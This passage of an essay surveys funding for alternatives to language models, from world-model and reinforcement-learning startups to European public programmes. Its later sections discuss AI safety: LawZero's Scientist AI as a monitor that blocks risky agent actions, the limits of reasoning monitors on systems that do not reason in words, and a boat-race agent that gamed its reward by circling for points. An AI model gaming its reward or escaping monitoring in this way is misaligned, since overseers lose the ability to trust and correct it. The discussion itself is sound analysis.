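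LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion that March from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. LeMagIT's *AMI Labs, la startup de Yann Le Cun lève plus d'un milliard* notes that the company had no product or research results of its own, though LeCun and some of his future colleagues had published a JEPA model with 1.6 billion weights in December 2025. The model interpreted images about as well as the best models with 2 billion weights and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. This efficiency doesn't show that the approach can plan long tasks better than a language model.

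Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, runs World Labs, which raised $1 billion in 2026. Another startup, Odyssey, raised $310 million. Its chief executive, Oliver Cameron, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Improving them will take much more data, and video of everyday tasks is harder to collect than text. Some startups pay people to cook and do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

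World models may not need to be a separate approach. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board, which it had never seen. In a later study, however, transformers learned to give nearly perfect driving directions for New York City, although their internal maps were full of impossible routes. Larger models may differ, and whether language models can learn accurate world models matters a great deal to AMI's investors.

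### Learning by trial and error alone

Language models get most of their knowledge from human writing, and reinforcement learning then improves how they use it. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants to leave out the human data. His precedent is AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.

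Chess suits this method because a program can play millions of games, and each has a clear result. Suppose a task involves 20 choices in a row, each with two options, and gives a reward only if all 20 are right. A system that guesses will succeed about once in a million (2²⁰) attempts. That takes 12 days at one second per attempt in a simulator, or 120 years at one hour per attempt in a laboratory. A language model that was trained on text about the task and makes each choice correctly 90 percent of the time would succeed in 12 percent (0.9²⁰) of its attempts.

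Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a partial answer in 2025, in which agents would use world models to predict the consequences of an action before taking it and would keep learning for months or years. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to work on continuous learning. One obstacle is that networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Sutton considers this entirely curable, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

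Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls the round Europe's largest seed investment ever. The company has no product, so investors are relying on what Silver and his colleagues achieved at DeepMind.

### Neurosymbolic systems and brain-like hardware

A neurosymbolic system could, for example, use a neural network to turn a word problem into an equation and an ordinary algebra program to solve it exactly. The Computing Community Consortium explains that combining them more closely is difficult because a network spreads its knowledge over many weights, while a logical program needs separate symbols. Nobody has found a general way to translate between the two forms.

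Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million in March 2026 for a system that proposes scientific hypotheses. Its co-founder Yuan Cao believes that language models can recombine what they know but cannot invent truly new concepts. The company says its system suggested a successful design for a strong, flexible and light sheet, with layers like the scales of a butterfly's wing. When a writer and an editor at the publication Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, so the example is weak evidence for Cao's argument. Language models can also use calculators and other symbolic tools, so developers could adopt much of this approach without giving up the transformer.

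Brain-like chips keep memory and calculation close together, which saves energy. The Computing Community Consortium warns that the chips' results can vary between runs and between machines, and that research on them is still sparse. In December 2025 the American startup Unconventional AI, which had no product yet, raised $475 million to build computers as energy-efficient as biology.

Analogue chips, a related idea, typically store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny component and apply each input as a voltage. The current through a component is the voltage times the conductance, and currents flowing into the same wire add up. The chip can therefore multiply a list of inputs by a table of weights in one step, though small variations in the components cause errors. According to Data Phoenix's *Fractile received a 5M award*, a British public agency paid the startup Fractile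 to test this kind of chip. Fractile later raised $220 million from private investors, listed in Verdict's *Fractile raises $220m funding*, for chips that run trained models. Such chips would make matrix multiplication cheaper, so they might strengthen the present approach instead of replacing it.

### How the sums compare with data-centre spending

AMI, World Labs, Odyssey, Ineffable, Unreasonable Labs, Unconventional AI and Fractile raised about $4.1 billion between them in these rounds. The five largest builders of data centres were expected to spend over $800 billion in 2026, or about $2.2 billion a day, so the seven companies' total would cover less than two days of that spending.

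That comparison makes the alternatives look less well funded than they are, because most data-centre spending serves existing products. If AMI or Ineffable spent $500 million on compute at $2 per GPU-hour, it could run about 9,500 GPUs for three years. That is nearly 2,000 times the compute used to train the text diffusion model LLaDA. The $500 million would pay for a serious trial of a new approach, but not for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

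The funding is also very uneven. Companies with famous founders can raise a billion dollars before they have any results, while Unreasonable Labs raised about one-eightieth as much as Ineffable.

### Public programmes in Europe

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a programme in 2024 to cut the cost of running large-scale AI by a factor of more than 1,000. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) describes twelve initial projects, including some that try to use noise and physical processes that ordinary chips suppress. ARIA soon had to compare them with commercial hardware that kept improving. Such improvement is a good reason to aim for a 1,000-fold reduction, because it shrinks a new chip's advantage during development. For example, suppose a new chip would cost a tenth as much to use as today's chips but takes five years to develop. If the cost of using ordinary chips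 halves every two years, it will fall by a factor of 5.7 in that time, and the new chip's advantage will shrink from 10-fold to 1.8-fold.

ARIA also found that a component could do well in a bench test and then lose its advantage in a full system. It has put £50 million into a shared laboratory where startups can run new hardware on real tasks alongside commercial machines, and the government has added £20 million. The laboratory plans to build a new experimental rack every six months. One of the first is testing whether older, cheaper GPUs can still run models efficiently, which could extend the use of chips that owners might otherwise replace.

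Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND) is running a €125 million competition. SPRIND's *Ten teams selected to take on the world's leading AI labs* (2026) sets out three stages:

| Stage | Teams | Maximum for each team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, to February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| Second | up to 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| Third, to autumn 2028 | up to 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

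SPRIND's *Three Frontier AI Labs for Europe* (2026) rules out gradual improvements to existing designs. To enter, a team had to promise at least a tenfold improvement in something important, such as energy use or the amount of data a model needs. The finalists include teams working on world models for robots, systems that keep learning, and a model that learns from the weights of other networks.

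SPRIND releases the money in stages, so it can stop funding teams along the way. Paying all ten teams the maximum of €26.5 million would cost €265 million, more than twice as much as paying in stages. But SPRIND makes its first cut about seven months after the teams start, which may be too soon for fundamental research. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has stressed that AMI cannot release a product in three months like an ordinary startup, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

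### American research computing and the case for public money

In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which offers researchers shared computing. Companies including Nvidia and Microsoft donated some of the computing time and services. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the full version, far more than the pilot received.

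The Computing Community Consortium argues that governments are usually the only funders of long-term work on unproven approaches, because companies compete to exploit what already works. It adds that American agencies funded neural network research for decades as part of a deliberately diversified portfolio. That account is generous to the agencies, since ARPA favoured symbolic AI and Canada's CIFAR later helped keep neural network research going. The billion-dollar funding rounds of 2026 also show that private investors will sometimes pay for fundamental research, at least when well-known researchers lead it.

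The Consortium recommends long-lived institutes for subjects that cross several disciplines, such as brain-like hardware. Physicists, neuroscientists and engineers could then work together for years, and students would have somewhere to learn the subject.

The OECD essay on the narrowing of AI research suggests influencing demand as well. For example, funders could create benchmarks that count energy use. Suppose one system answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly using 100 units of energy, and another answers 85 correctly using 10. A test of accuracy alone ranks the first system higher, but the second gives 8.5 correct answers per unit of energy and the first gives 0.9. The essay also proposes using AI in fields where deep learning is less suitable, and rules that make developers bear the environmental costs of their methods.

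### LawZero: an approach chosen for safety

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who revived neural networks, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives Canada's share as C$150 million and Germany's as €100 million.

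LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely a statement is to be true without pursuing goals of its own. It could be used to check other AI systems. If an AI agent proposed deleting files, for instance, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a simple program would block the deletion if that probability was too high.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a mathematical argument that this design is safe. The argument applies to the finished model only if the model meets certain conditions, which is difficult to check in a large network. Users could also turn a pure predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action. The design may therefore remove one source of danger, a model's own hidden aims, without preventing misuse.

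Scale is another problem. At the launch, Bengio said that a monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it checks, and that LawZero would demonstrate the method so that others would pay to train it at the scale of the leading models (quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). At $41 billion per gigawatt, the full C$300 million (about US$215 million) would buy a data centre of roughly 5 megawatts.

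### When a spread of approaches pays

Suppose the leading approach has a 60 percent chance of reaching some goal, such as a reliable household robot, and three others have a 15 percent chance each. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is:

1 − 0.40 × 0.85³ = 0.75

If paying for the three other approaches cuts the leading approach's chance of success to 55 percent, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is still 1 − 0.45 × 0.85³, or 72 percent. Funding all four would do worse than funding the leader alone only if the leader's chance fell below 35 percent.

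A loss of five points seems pessimistic if the leader gives up only money, because $4.1 billion is about half a percent of $800 billion. Experienced researchers are scarcer than money, and four of the six co-founders Ineffable named in September 2026 had worked with Silver at DeepMind.

Correlated failures shrink the benefit. The rivals help only in the 40 cases out of 100 in which the leader fails, so what matters is how likely each rival is to succeed in those cases. If the rivals remain independent of one another there, the chance of at least one success is:

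| Each rival's chance when the leader fails | Leader at 60 percent | Leader cut to 55 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 60 percent | 55 percent |
| 5 percent | 66 percent | 61 percent |
| 15 percent | 75 percent | 72 percent |
| 30 percent | 86 percent | 85 percent |

When the rivals' chance drops to 5 percent, they add almost nothing after subtracting what the leader loses. When it rises to 30 percent, they are worth much more than in the independent case. A funder should therefore look for approaches that would still work if the leading one failed, even if their overall chances are no better than other candidates'.

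Which other approaches would help depends on why the leading one fails. If human text turns out to teach models too little about the physical world, AMI and Ineffable would become more promising. If the obstacle is a shortage of GPUs or electricity, both companies would probably suffer too. Ineffable will use Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). Google and Nvidia are also among its investors, according to the British Business Bank, so a slump in AI could cut off its hardware and its funding at the same time. More efficient brain-like chips would be most useful in a power shortage.

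These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The calculation supports some spending on alternatives under a wide range of assumptions, but a government cannot use it to decide whether to spend €100 million or €10 billion. Private investors will probably spend less than would be best for society, since in Acemoglu's model much of the benefit of a reserve technology goes to people other than the investors.

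### Small trials, official choices and lost time

A small trial of a new approach may fail only because it is small. Language models became useful after developers made them hundreds of times larger, and someone who judged the approach by its early versions could easily have dismissed it.

Funders can reduce this problem by measuring how fast an approach improves with more compute. Suppose the leading approach makes errors on 20 percent of tasks and a rival on 30 percent, but each doubling of compute cuts the leader's errors by 10 percent and the rival's by 15 percent. After seven doublings, or 128 times as much compute, both would make errors on about 9.6 percent of tasks, and beyond that the rival would make fewer. Three or four small training runs could reveal the trend. But small runs can also mislead, as MiniMax found with its hybrid, so a funder needs enough money to test at least one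 or two promising approaches at large scale.

Klinger and colleagues expected officials to struggle to choose among neglected ideas. SPRIND handled this sensibly by setting a performance target and letting the teams and a jury of outside specialists choose the method. Fashion can still influence the result. In March 2026, LeBrun predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money.

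Officials may also pay for what private investors would have funded anyway. The British Business Bank put $20 million into Ineffable, which is less than 2 percent of the round but more than Unreasonable Labs raised in total. The investment may have been a reasonable way to keep the company in Britain, which was part of the government's aim. But the money would probably have done more to preserve a variety of approaches at a company that could not attract Google and Nvidia.

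Spreading effort could also let competitors get ahead. This is a serious concern for a company or country near the lead, but less so for one that is behind. Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's competitions, says that copying what the leading laboratories did five years ago would leave Europe five years behind. An unusual approach may give Europe a better chance of catching up than a smaller version of what those laboratories are doing.

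Another argument for staying with the leading approach is that language models may discover the approach that replaces them. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, thinks this is possible but unlikely soon, because models will find it hard to go beyond the current approach. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. If they are right, funders may need to support fewer separate laboratories, but someone will still have to pay for large-scale tests of unfamiliar ideas.

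### Why a new approach may be less safe

Marblestone also argues that the world may have "dodged a bullet" by developing language models first. A model that learns from a vast amount of human writing picks up roughly normal human values, which developers can then adjust. A system that learns only from rewards has no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, an agent was supposed to win a boat race but got points for hitting targets along the way, so it drove in circles collecting points and never finished. A similar mistake would be much more serious in a system managing a hospital or power grid.

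Most research on AI safety in recent years has used language models, and some of it may not apply to other kinds of AI. Monitors that read a model's reasoning work only if the model reasons in ordinary words. There is no reason to expect a system that has never learned from human text to reason in a language people understand, and JEPA makes its predictions as lists of numbers. Researchers would have to develop new ways to inspect such systems, perhaps after the systems had become powerful.

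The portfolio calculation can include this risk. In 100 possible futures, the leader succeeds in 60. If 5 percent of those successes produce a system that people cannot control, that makes 3 disasters. The three rivals add another 15 successes, and if 20 percent of these turn out badly, that makes 3 more. Adding the rivals therefore raises the number of successes by a quarter and doubles the number of disasters.

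This argument applies to some approaches much more than others. Neurosymbolic systems may be easier to inspect, because a logical program can show each step of its derivation, and LawZero is trying to make a system without goals. The safety advantage of language models may also be shrinking as developers train them with more reinforcement learning. Funders therefore have good reason to choose alternatives carefully, but not to avoid them altogether. They could require each team to study how to supervise its system while the system is still small, and make money for larger trials depend on the results.

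### Comparing the tools

Governments have several ways to keep other approaches available:

| Tool | When the money arrives | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Before there are results | Early research | Reviewers may prefer familiar ideas |
| Prizes | After success | Clear goals that teams can nearly reach | Teams need other money first |
| Shared hardware | As computing time or test equipment | Trials by many small groups | It helps only methods that can run on it |
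| Public purchasing | When a product is ready | New chips and finished systems | Buyers tend to test for today's needs |
| Preserved skills | Every year for a decade or more | Approaches that are out of favour | The group may never get a large trial |

A pure prize costs the government nothing if every team fails, but it can exclude the most neglected approaches. Suppose a team must spend 10 to compete for a prize of 100. With a 15 percent chance of winning, it would gain 5 on average, so an investor might fund the attempt. With a 5 percent chance, it would lose 5 on average. SPRIND's staged funding avoids much of this problem because teams receive money before they succeed.

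Public purchasing helps at a later stage. In the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), the UK government promises £150 million for new chips that run trained models, as part of a £750 million supercomputer that will combine several kinds of hardware. A guaranteed first customer could have helped Graphcore, which struggled to find buyers for its unusual processors. But if officials test the chips on today's language models, the tests will favour hardware that suits transformers. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) notes that the announcement is unclear about how far purchases will favour British firms. Supporting domestic industry is a legitimate aim, but buying British chips would not necessarily support a different approach to AI.

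Britain also has a scheme worth up to £100 million to make the government an early customer for AI companies. According to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, it covers problems such as hospital waiting lists and cyber security. A company could often solve such problems fastest with an existing language model, so the scheme may help new suppliers more than new approaches to AI.

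Shared hardware outlasts any single project, so if one team fails, the next can use the same equipment. But a public supercomputer with only GPUs would leave out approaches that need other chips. The British plan to combine different kinds of chips is therefore more useful for supporting alternatives, even if it makes the machine harder to program.

Preserving skills is the cheapest of these tools. A group of 50 researchers, at $300,000 each a year including equipment, would cost $15 million a year. Ten groups working on different approaches would cost $150 million a year, which the five largest data-centre builders together spend in less than two hours. Britain's hardware plan includes £12 million for a doctoral training centre in chip design. The centre could support such groups if some of its students work on unusual chips. None of the groups could afford a full-scale trial, but if one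 found a strong trend, a government or company could pay for larger experiments without first training people to run them.
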